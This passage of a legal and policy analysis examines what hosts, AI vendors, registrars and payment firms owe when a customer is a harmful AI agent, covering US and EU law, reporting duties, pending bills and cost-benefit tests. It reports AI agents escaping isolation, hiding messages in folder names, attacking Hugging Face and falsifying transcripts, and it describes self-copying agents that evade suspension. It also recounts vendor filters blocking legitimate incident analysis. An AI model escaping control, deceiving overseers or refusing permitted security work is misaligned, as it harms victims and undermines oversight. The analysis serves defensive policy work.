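A registrar may learn that a customer intends fraud by asking why the customer wants forty misspellings of a bank's name, and a hosting company's employee may learn this by reading the agent's instructions. The provider then has to decide quickly what to do about the customer and whom to tell. US law rarely requires the provider to act, and privacy law hinders some of the steps that would help a victim most.

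### What the provider may do and must do

Suppose a US host has read an agent's plan to steal from a named bank's customers. The agent has rented a mail server but hasn't sent any emails.

| Step | Position in US law | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the next sale | Allowed; sanctions law requires it for listed customers | Promises in an existing contract |
| Suspend the account | Allowed if the terms permit it | Innocent people may depend on the account |
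| Preserve evidence | Allowed; compulsory if a government agency asks | Cost, and promises to delete data |
| Tell the operator | Allowed | The operator may be the fraudster |
| Warn the bank | Allowed in part | Private messages are mostly off limits |
| Tell the police | Allowed if someone may die or be seriously hurt; otherwise in part | Private messages again |
| Alert other providers | Allowed in part | Private messages, and competition law |

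A host that deletes an agent's server also deletes the evidence on it. It would do better to cut the server off from the internet and copy its disk before asking the operator for an explanation, so that a fraudster doesn't have time to finish the fraud. A bank that asks for an explanation would also have to keep any suspicious activity report secret.

The main privacy obstacle to reporting is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally forbids companies that serve the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications. Contents include the meaning of a message, so the ban also covers paraphrases. A provider may disclose contents to a government agency in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. A host that found instructions to poison a reservoir could therefore call the FBI. To report a plan to empty bank accounts, the host would need another exception,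 such as the customer's consent in the terms of service or the need to protect the host's own property.

The rule for account records is looser, so the host may give a customer's name, payment details and network addresses to any private party, including the bank or a competing host. It can therefore tell the bank who rented the mail server more easily than it can describe the emails. Courts haven't settled whether the Act covers instructions that a customer sends to a language model, so an API vendor may have more freedom than a host to disclose them.

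European data protection law treats reporting a suspected crime to the authorities as a legitimate interest, which makes reporting easier. But it restricts private databases of criminal offences, so a blacklist of suspected fraudsters may need a basis in national law. An agent has no data protection rights, but its operator does, and so do the victims whose passwords may be on the server.

EU hosts must report suspected threats to life. The closest US equivalent requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse images to report them to a national clearing house, though it needn't search for them. No similar federal duty covers planned frauds or murders. Concealing a felony is a federal crime, but a provider doesn't commit it by merely keeping quiet.

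Competition law is less of an obstacle to sharing alerts about customers than companies sometimes suggest. In *Cement Manufacturers v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court let competitors exchange information to protect themselves against dishonest buyers. US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The legal risk rises if competitors agree not to serve a customer, so each provider should decide for itself how to respond to an alert.

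### The duty to warn

US courts have occasionally required someone to act on a threat they heard in confidence. The best-known case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman. The psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they released Poddar when he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later Poddar killed her.

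California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an intended victim if they know, or by the standards of their profession should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. A warning is one way to do this, and calling the police may be another. The duty comes from the special relationship between therapist and patient.

The same court set a limit in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in the neighbourhood, and he killed one. The court found no duty to warn, because the threat didn't identify a victim. It would be even harder to establish a duty to warn about an agent instructed to destroy humanity.

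*Tarasoff* doesn't automatically apply to companies. A therapist has clinical training and perhaps a few dozen patients, while an API vendor may have hundreds of millions of users whom its staff never meet. But the comparison becomes more plausible once an employee has read a particular customer's threats and judged how dangerous that customer is, because this is close to the assessment that created the therapist's duty. A host that has only seen heavy traffic has not made such an assessment.

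### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

OpenAI's head of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but saw no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by the US plaintiffs' law firm Edelson, cites reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to contact the police.

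According to the website Seek Your Sounds, OpenAI explained its high threshold by saying that unnecessary referrals can cause distress, for instance when officers turn up at a young person's home. The company contacted Canada's national police after the attack. It also met provincial officials the day after the shooting, in a meeting arranged beforehand, but the province says OpenAI didn't mention the account.

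The ban also failed, because OpenAI's system for spotting returning offenders missed a second account, which the company found only after the attacker's name became public.

O'Leary's letter said OpenAI had already relaxed its criteria so that a user doesn't have to reveal a target, a method and a time before the company makes a referral. It had also brought in mental health experts to help with difficult cases. The company promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police and to get better at catching people who return after a ban. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. A referral might still not have prevented the attack, because the police would have had to find grounds to act more than seven months before it.

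These are company policies, which OpenAI can change. The provincial government sued OpenAI in California for not notifying the police, according to Rossland Telegraph's *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI* (2026). The suit could lead a court to decide whether anything like *Tarasoff* applies to an AI company. The province has also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to hold AI to account, as The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports. Separately, OpenAI is challenging an order from the provincial privacy commissioner to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

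### What carries over to an agent

Suspension is a much stronger measure against an agent than against a person, because an agent that loses its model can't plan anything until it finds another. The customer in Tumbler Ridge was a person, who remained just as dangerous after losing the account. Suspending an agent is also easier to justify on weak evidence, because a paused program doesn't suffer.

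A referral is harder to make when the customer is an agent, because police can't visit it as they would a person. The vendor needs to give them an operator's name or at least the location of a server. If the operator is innocent and the agent has gone wrong, a police visit could be as distressing as the ones OpenAI wanted to avoid. A phone call from the vendor to the operator might solve the problem sooner.

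"Imminent" also means something different for an agent. A person may talk about violence for months before acting, while an agent with a budget can go from a plan to a purchase in seconds. A vendor that waited for evidence of when the agent would act would often be too late. The agent's logs may provide clearer evidence, since they can show which steps it has already taken.

Banned customers opening second accounts is almost the same problem with agents as with people, except that agents can open them faster. A provider that bans an agent's account should therefore look immediately for other accounts with the same payment source or instructions.

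### How notice travelled in two incidents

Two breaches in 2026 by agents that OpenAI operated show how slowly a warning can reach the people who need it. The agents weren't anyone's paying customers, but they used other companies' services much as a harmful customer might.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating on a message board they had made themselves. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives most of the following timeline:

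- *9 to 13 July.* The agents broke out and used another company's storage service as a base, through a customer's exposed password. Once inside Hugging Face, they went from one machine to administrative control of several clusters in under 13 hours.
- *16 July.* Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had attacked it. It had told the police but didn't know who was responsible.
- *17 July.* OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
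- *19 July.* A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity on its own systems, which seemed unrelated.
- *20 July.* OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its records showed the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.
- *21 July.* OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

OpenAI therefore took about a week after the attack to discover its part in it, despite an apparent warning. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI shut down a message channel after an internal incident on 4 July, and that the agents built a new one by using folder names as messages.

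The two companies solved the case by comparing passwords and account names. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack but didn't list the accounts and servers involved. If Hugging Face already had the server's name by then and had sent it privately to the main AI companies, OpenAI might have recognised it four days earlier. The storage company also held part of the evidence, in an account that seemed to belong to an ordinary customer.

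Other AI vendors' safeguards also slowed down the victim, Hugging Face. The company wanted a commercial model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the vendors' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A vendor that suspends every account handling malicious code may therefore suspend the people responding to an attack.

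The Australian government waited much longer. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government didn't hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Slow detection or slow disclosure can cause such a gap, and a reporting deadline shortens only the delay in disclosure.

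California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled people about safety. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants court-ordered changes and $2,500 for each violation of its unfair competition law. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge and that the lawsuit singles the company out. The case concerns a developer's own tests, so a win for California wouldn't directly create duties for companies that sell to agents.

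### What developers have to report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require developers to report incidents. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Renting a server to an agent does not by itself bring a company under either law.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
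| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer knows or reasonably believes an incident has occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |

The deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", which California defines narrowly. Most of the categories in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) require a death, an injury, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The 24-hour rule also applies only once the developer has a critical safety incident to report. A vendor that found only a plan to poison a reservoir would probably not have to report it under this law.

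KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack because the law excludes safety evaluations. But that exclusion appears in only one category of reportable incident, models deceiving their developer to get around its controls, and it applies to tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI was testing hacking, and METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so California could argue that this was reportable deception. It would also have to show that the deception materially increased a catastrophic risk, which would be difficult because all the falsification METR saw was small in scale.

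Suppliers may report voluntarily, because both laws require a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. A host could use it to describe what an agent had done on its servers. The state must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report, though victims can't sue under the Act, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk information.

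Google is both a developer and a supplier, since it makes advanced models and rents out servers, but these laws would make it report only incidents involving its own models. If an agent running on another company's model rented a Google server, Google would have no duty under them to report what the agent did there.

### Agents that copy themselves

Suspension becomes harder if an agent can copy itself. An agent built with a program like OpenClaw consists mainly of a few text files that describe its personality, goals and memory. The program is free to download and a vendor supplies the model, so the agent would not need to copy the model's weights to spread. Some researchers call an agent that spreads by copying these text files a *personality self-replicator*. Researchers worried about self-copying mostly considered a model stealing its own weights, which is difficult because the weight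 files are so large.

The text files might take up 50 kilobytes, while the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte, 20 million times as much. Over a home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second, the files would take 0.04 seconds and the weights more than nine days.

Suppose an operator tells an agent to back itself up and then goes to bed. The agent uses the operator's cloud account to rent a server, installs the free program, copies its files and starts the second agent. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but if the operator loses interest and the copy earns enough to pay its own bills, it no longer has an owner and can make more copies. The copies that are best at earning money and avoiding suspension will survive longest, so later copies may be better at both even if nobody designed them to be.

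Such an agent costs little to copy because other companies provide the expensive parts, but relying on those companies is also its main weakness. A host can switch off its server, and a stablecoin issuer can freeze its money. The model vendor is best placed to stop it, since copies are likely to send the vendor similar instructions wherever they run. If the vendor recognised those instructions, it could cut off every copy at once.

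An agent can respond by rewording its instructions, switching to another vendor or renting from a host that doesn't vet its customers. It could also run an open-weight model, which no vendor can switch off. That would probably require a server with several advanced chips, making the agent much more expensive to run and easier for a host to notice.

Sceptics replied in early 2026 that this was unlikely to happen soon, because the best models were expensive to run continuously and an agent would struggle to earn enough to pay for them. Those models were also fairly passive and usually asked permission before doing anything drastic. One sceptic expected this to change within six to nine months, as open-weight models caught up.

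That time has passed. GLM-5.2's work for Hugging Face shows that an open-weight model can handle demanding technical tasks, though not that it could support itself. The July attack also weakens the argument that agents are passive, because nobody told those agents to attack another company. But OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be unusually persistent and reduced the safeguards for the test, so ordinary commercial agents may behave much better.

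Even a successful self-replicator might do only about as much harm as a computer virus, through scams, spam and stolen computing time. Such harm can still be expensive and hard to stop. Police from eight countries took down the Emotet malware network in January 2021, and it was spreading again before the end of the year.

### Why one suspension may only move the agent

When an agent can replace its lost copies, finding one helps little unless the other hosts hear about it. Suppose an agent keeps copies at ten hosts, and any surviving copy can replace the others by the next day. If each host independently has a 50% chance of finding its copy on a given day, the chance that all ten do so on the same day is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. Now suppose the first host to find a copy sends the others a description that gives each of the remaining nine a 95% chance of finding theirs that day. The chance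 of removing every copy rises to 0.95⁹, or about 63%. These numbers are invented and ignore hosts that don't cooperate.

Other industries already share warnings of this kind.

| Arrangement | Who can take part | What they share | Who must act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act | Regulated financial firms that register with FinCEN | Suspicions of money laundering or terrorist financing | Nobody |
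| Cybersecurity: Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Companies and government bodies | Technical signs of an attack | Nobody |
| Domain names: ICANN contracts | Anyone can send a report | Evidence of phishing, malware and similar abuse | The registrar |

The financial arrangement protects members from lawsuits over what they share, which makes them more willing to name a suspect. But hosting companies can't join, so a bank couldn't use the arrangement to warn a hosting company about an agent that was paying it. Members also can't reveal whether they have filed a suspicious activity report.

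Hosts and AI vendors can use the cybersecurity law, which protects them from lawsuits and competition claims. Before sharing information, they must remove personal details unrelated to the threat. The law would cover the addresses of the fake bank's servers but not an agent's plan to buy poison, which isn't an attack on a computer. Its protections lapsed in October 2025 before Congress revived them with a short extension, so a company should check that they are in force before relying on them.

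Domain registration is the only one of the three in which the recipient of a report has to act on it. Since April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars to act promptly when they have actionable evidence that someone is using a domain for phishing. A free service called NetBeacon forwards complaints to the right registrar. The duty covers only the reported domain, so the bank might have to send forty reports. In 2025, ICANN's policy council took up a proposal that would make registrars check a customer's other domains after finding a malicious one, which would help when an agent has bought domains in bulk.

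In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI companies that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, announced a voluntary agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Most small hosts, registrars and payment companies aren't members, but an agent banned by a large vendor may well turn to them next.

A useful alert about an agent would list things it can't easily change, such as a funded wallet or the account that first paid for it. It could also include distinctive passages from its instructions, if privacy law allowed the sender to share them. An exact fingerprint of its files would be much less useful, because changing a single character in them would change the fingerprint.

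Sharing alerts also spreads mistakes. Google's wrongful ban of Noah's account affected only Google's services, but a shared alert could have cut off the same developer everywhere. An alert should therefore include the evidence, an expiry date and the name of someone who can correct it. Providers that receive one could pause the agent's riskiest activities, such as bulk email, while they check their own records.

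## One purchase under every regime, and the case for a new duty

Suppose an agent announces on a social network that it will disable the control systems of the water utility in Ashmere, an invented town. The post gives the address of a self-hosted wallet and asks for donations. Over the next day the agent spends $460 from that wallet:

- $40 on a rented server
- $300 on prepaid access to a language model
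- $120 on a freelancer from a labour marketplace, who has to photograph the equipment cabinets outside a pumping station. A payment processor turns the agent's stablecoins into dollars for the marketplace.

The host and the API vendor ask only for an email address, and the agent has its own mailbox. Nobody knows who the operator is, or whether the agent still has one. A security researcher sees the post, traces the wallet's payments on the blockchain to the businesses that received them, and emails each business a copy of the post. Without that email, probably none of them would connect the post with a customer.

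A real attack came fairly close to this. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes how someone broke into the office network of a water utility near Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026. Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work, and OpenAI's models sorted the stolen data. The attacker hadn't set out to reach the water controls. Claude found a server that linked them to the office network, rated it a valuable target, and tried a long list of likely passwords on its login page. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got any further. Nobody has identified the attacker.

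### What each provider must do

The table assumes that each provider has read the researcher's email. For the EU column, the utility and all its suppliers are in Europe.

| Provider | What it can see | Must do in the US | Must do in the EU | May do | Risk if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Email address, wallet, traffic to the utility | Obey court orders and sanctions law | Report a suspected threat to life or safety | Cut off the server, copy its disk, warn the utility | Negligence suit if people fall ill; in the EU, also fines and loss of protection from liability |
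| API vendor | Instructions, plans and code | Same as the host | Unclear whether the host's duty applies | Suspend the account, look for copies of the agent | Same suit, with a weaker defence if its model wrote the attack code |
| Processor | Wallet, amount, name of the marketplace | Run anti-laundering checks; report suspicious payments of $2,000 or more | Get the payer's name; report suspected terrorist financing of any amount | Refuse the payment, report it voluntarily | Regulatory penalties |
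| Marketplace | The job, and others from the same customer | Same as the host | Same as the host | Cancel the job, warn the freelancer | Same as the host |
| Freelancer | One odd errand | Not knowingly help with a crime | Same | Ask why, refuse, tell the utility | Prosecution, if aware of the plan |

A US host could read the email and leave the server running without breaking any duty to report. This would still be unwise, because federal law makes it a crime to supply services knowing that they will help someone carry out certain acts of terrorism, which include some attacks on computers. But prosecutors would have to show that a person was planning such an attack, and if the agent had no operator, there might be no such person.

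The host could also warn people. The post is public, so privacy law doesn't stop anyone from forwarding it to the utility. The private files on the server are harder to share, unless the host believes lives are in danger. The Stored Communications Act, as FindLaw reproduces it, also lets a provider give the police anything it came across inadvertently that appears to concern a crime, even if no lives are at risk. A technician who found the plan while repairing the server could rely on this, but a team that had gone looking for it probably couldn't.

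An EU host has less choice, because Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires it to report suspected crimes that threaten life or safety. The agent might mean to stop the billing software or the chlorine pumps, and the host can't tell which from the post. Hospitals need clean water, so reporting the threat would be sensible. If the host can't tell which member state is concerned, it can inform the police in its own country, Europol, or both. The article doesn't require it to switch off the server.

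The freelancer is the only human the agent deals with directly, and currently owes the utility very little. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that courts may come to expect people who work for AI agents to take reasonable care that a job is lawful. Someone who accepted a huge money transfer for an agent without asking questions would then be negligent. Photographing a cabinet from a public road is much less suspicious, so a court would probably expect a freelancer to refuse only after learning about the post.

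### When the aim is only inferable

If there were no post and no email, the host would see a cheap server sending a lot of traffic to a utility. The marketplace would see a request for photographs, and the processor would see a $120 payment. Only the API vendor would have enough evidence to suspect an attack, because its records would show the agent working through default passwords for water controls, much as Claude did in Mexico.

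The vendor could still be wrong, since utilities pay people to test their defences this way. It could find out by calling the utility, but US law doesn't require it to, and it might have to disclose a customer's private instructions to explain why it was asking. In the EU, heavy traffic to a utility probably wouldn't make it apparent enough that the activity was illegal for a host to lose its protection from liability.

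### When the operator is known

Now suppose the agent buys everything through its operator's own accounts, as Cloudflare has allowed since April. The providers and the police can contact the operator, and the utility has someone to sue. If the operator asked for the attack, a host that knowingly helped could also be sued for aiding it.

If the operator only told the agent to make money from security flaws, it is less clear that anyone has committed a crime. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, would not bring such a charge over the recent attacks by AI companies' own agents. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law,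 thinks only the first company whose agents did this could say it didn't know they might. That argument is stronger against a company with a record of such incidents than against a customer running an agent for the first time.

### When the service needs no identity check

Some sellers advertise that customers don't need an account. Abbababa's *Digital Cash for AI* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells infrastructure to agents, promises that "access is granted based on payment, not identity". It also presents the company's service as a step towards agents that don't belong to any owner or company. The technology has respectable uses too. Cloudflare, for example, supports the same kind of payment for businesses that want to charge agents for data or tools.

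A host like Abbababa could respond to the researcher's email almost as well as an ordinary host could. It could switch off the server and copy the disk. It couldn't tell the police who rented the server, but an email address wouldn't have helped them much either if it was for the agent's own mailbox. The bigger difference is that the agent could then pay from a new wallet and have another server within minutes. The advertising alone probably wouldn't make the host liable in the US. In the EU, the host would have the same duty to report the threat as any other host.

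### Why providers might owe more

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. After the researcher's email, the Ashmere host is a good candidate because it can stop a $40 server with one command, while the police would need days to find it.

The providers may also be the only parties victims can pursue. The attacker in Mexico has escaped so far, but the companies that supplied the models are known. If nobody can find an operator, victims can only seek compensation from the providers or bear the loss themselves.

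Blycha and colleagues argue that, when a company deploys an agent, the legal test is whether someone could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Agents have broken into computers often enough that another break-in is foreseeable. For a company that chose to run an agent, this seems to answer the objection that nobody can predict what an agent will do. The argument is weaker against a host with a million customers, which can foresee that some of them will do harm but not which ones.

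The host may not be the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, either. The Mexican attack failed at a login page protected by a single password, and Dragos notes that attackers using AI still mostly rely on weak or default passwords. A utility can change a default password for almost nothing, which protects it against attackers using any host. The host has an advantage only when it has specific information that the utility lacks, and once the host shares that information, the utility can often do more with it.

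### The case against a wider duty

If a provider has to pay for missing an attacker but not for cutting off an honest customer, it will cut off too many honest customers. Hugging Face's security staff ran into this problem when AI vendors' filters blocked their analysis of the July attack. A duty to prevent harm would need to come with a duty to correct mistakes quickly.

It would also mean more surveillance. To find 100 harmful agents among a million accounts, software has to examine all million. EU law bans any general obligation to do this. In the US, compulsory searches could make prosecutions harder. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, but it can also apply to a private company that searches on the government's behalf. A court might therefore throw out evidence that a host found only because a statute required it to search. That is one reason the US law on child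 sexual abuse images doesn't require providers to search for them.

Small firms would pay more per customer. If a compliance officer costs $80,000 a year, a host with a million customers spends eight cents on each, but a host with 2,000 customers spends $40. Some small hosts would close or stop accepting agents, and their customers would move to the largest companies.

Harmful customers may move too, either to another host in the same country or beyond the reach of its laws. A critic quoted by Computer Weekly argued that a bill to require shutdown controls for AI "controls providers, not crime", because criminals can run open or foreign copies of a model that no US order can reach. The critic also called detection the real bottleneck and complained that nobody had defined what happens after a false alarm.

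Finally, some people could lose access to services they need. A blind customer might rely on an agent because a company's website doesn't work with a screen reader, and a refugee might have no document that a host accepts. The EU addressed this problem in banking by giving everyone who lives there legally a right to a basic payment account, subject to money laundering checks. Nobody has a similar right to a server or a language model. If the law required providers to refuse agents, legislators would have to decide which services are basic enough to need such a right.

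### What a check costs and what it saves

US courts have a rough test for whether a precaution was worth taking. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner who skips a precaution is careless if its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss the accident would cause.

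The remaining figures in this calculation are illustrative. A host has 1,000,000 agent accounts, and checking each costs $2, or $2 million in total. The accounts include 100 harmful agents, each of which would cause $200,000 of damage, or $20 million in total. The check also suspends 1% of honest customers by mistake, and each loses $100 of business, which adds about $1 million to the cost.

| Share of the damage prevented | Damage avoided | Gain after the cost of checking | Gain after mistakes as well |
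|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 million | −$1 million | −$2 million |
| 10% | $2 million | 0 | −$1 million |
| 15% | $3 million | $1 million | 0 |
| 30% | $6 million | $4 million | $3 million |

So the same $2 check is well worth its cost if it prevents 30% of the damage, but not if it prevents only 5%. If half the agents that the host turns away cause the same damage from somewhere else, a check that blocks 30% of them prevents only 15% of the damage, and the gain disappears once we count the check's mistakes. Nobody has good measurements of how effective identity checks on hosting customers are.

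The risk of rare disasters strengthens the case for the check. If one of the 100 agents also had a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, the expected damage would rise from $20 million to $30 million. The check would then cover its cost by preventing about 7% of the damage instead of 10%. A legislator who worries mainly about water supplies could therefore favour checks that cost more than they save in ordinary fraud.

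Checking fewer accounts more carefully can prevent much more damage per dollar. Suppose the host spends $20 on each of the 10,000 accounts with the most worrying traffic or complaints, and 50 of the harmful agents are in this group. The checks cost $200,000. If they stop 30% of those agents, they prevent $3 million of damage, or 15 times their cost. Checking every account and stopping the same share of harmful agents would prevent damage worth three times the cost.

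The Ashmere email is an even easier case. An hour of an employee's time and the losses of a customer whom the host paused by mistake might total $500. Suppose one such threat in 100 is real, and a real one would cause $2 million of damage. Suppose also that pausing one server stops a real threat only one time in ten, because the agent can usually find another server. The expected saving is 1/100 × 1/10 × $2,000,000, or $2,000, four times the cost.

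Hand's test can't create a duty by itself. It helps a court decide whether someone was careless, but only after the court has found that they owed the victim reasonable care. US hosts mostly don't owe strangers that care. The test is more useful to a legislature deciding whether they should. Strangers would get most of the savings from the checks, while the host and its customers would pay for them, so hosts are unlikely to run enough checks voluntarily.

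### Bills that would make developers and operators pay

Congress has mostly considered duties for the companies that build or run agents. The *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the law firm Steptoe's list of pending bills, has a separate category for restrictions on AI developers and deployers. None of the bills below appears to have become law.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, would amend the hacking law to hold agents' operators and developers criminally and civilly liable (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and didn't take reasonable precautions, and the US and state attorneys general could bring cases (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Representative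 Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). An older bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, has sections on harm caused by developers and deployers, and another on registering foreign AI providers.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked Congress in September to go further and adopt strict liability for developers, so that victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of the Republican party. President Trump and others want to hold back on regulation to compete with China, and the White House instead got AI executives to sign a safety commitment that Trump called "morally binding". Democrats at the hearing favoured mandatory safety standards.

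A host that only rented out a server would probably be neither a developer nor an operator under these bills. The bills would still weaken the case for making hosts liable, because the Ashmere utility could sue the company whose model ran the agent even if no operator was ever found. But if the agent ran an open-weight model from a company that US courts couldn't reach, the host would again be the only business within reach.

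### A duty to act on specific notice

The narrowest duty for providers would begin when someone sends them credible evidence about a particular customer. The provider would have to look at the evidence promptly, pause whatever could cause serious harm, and tell the police if lives were at risk. EU hosts already have much of this duty, and registrars have a version of it in their contracts with ICANN. Ramakrishnan suggests that a supplier should pay if it recklessly ignores strong evidence, which would have a similar effect.

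No US bill described here would impose this duty on ordinary hosts. The closest is the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to act against a system that might cause a catastrophe, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office. Because the notice would come from the government, the Ashmere researcher would first have to persuade officials that a customer with $460 posed a serious threat.

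Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* finds no specific guidance in Britain on who is liable when an agent initiates a payment. It suggests that payment firms and retailers may need a way to suspend an agent immediately if it behaves strangely. A firm that can't do this would find it hard to meet a duty to act on notice.

People would also send false notices. A business could report a competitor's agent the night before a big sale. The Digital Services Act deals with this partly by requiring platforms to stop processing notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. A US law could add a penalty for knowingly false reports and require the provider to restore service quickly after a mistake.

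This design keeps cost, surveillance and exclusion low, because it affects only customers someone has complained about. It does nothing when an agent does not disclose its aim.

### Stricter checks for riskier services

Laws on explosives precursors and DNA already set checks according to what the customer could do with the product, and the calculation above suggests that this is a much better use of money than checking everyone. Egan and Heim's scheme does the same for computing power, but a version for agents would need checks based on what the service allows as well as how much of it a customer rents. Scanning thousands of other computers, sending bulk email and renting many machines at once all seem riskier than running a website.

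The industry would probably accept this more readily than universal identity checks, which the Internet Infrastructure Coalition and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed. It might still miss the Ashmere agent, which needs one small server and attacks one target. A tier for traffic aimed at water, power and hospital systems would catch more of these attacks. It would also flag people who test those systems professionally, who would need a way to register in advance.

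### Refusing agents that nobody answers for

Some proposals would stop providers from serving an agent unless a person or company was accountable for it. Blycha and colleagues want registration to become a condition of taking part in the economy and advise organisations to admit only registered agents. Arbel and colleagues would require something similar through A-corps.

Congress is considering milder versions. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, describes a bill under which NIST would write standards for finding the agents on an organisation's network, verifying who built and operates them, and revoking their access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when they buy and deploy agents. For everyone else, the standards would be guidance. Senator Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would create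 a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would make AI web crawlers disclose their identity and purpose, according to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026), though the operator of a crawler with a harmful purpose could misstate that purpose.

GoDaddy, which sells domain names and hosting, supports the Gottheimer bill. So does Infoblox, which praised it for promoting standards built on infrastructure such as the domain name system. Both companies could gain business from such standards, but GoDaddy's support is still notable because, as a registrar, it would be among the first businesses to apply them to customers.

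NIST also took public comments on the security of AI agents until 9 March and on their identity and authorisation until 2 April (*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, 2026). Those consultations concern technical standards, so they are unlikely to settle what a host owes a water utility.

A complete ban on ownerless agents would be hard to enforce, since an agent can pose as a person or pay someone to sign for it. Providers could get much of the benefit by asking an operator to come forward only when something goes wrong. The Ashmere host could pause the server and give the operator 24 hours to explain the post. An honest operator whose agent had malfunctioned would probably welcome the message. If nobody replied, the host would close the account without deciding whether the threat was real.

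### Protection for careful providers

A legislature could also reward good systems instead of punishing individual failures. Haykel's immunity for audited companies, the exemption in the 2024 proposal on cloud customers and the rule for marketplaces in EU explosives law all work this way.

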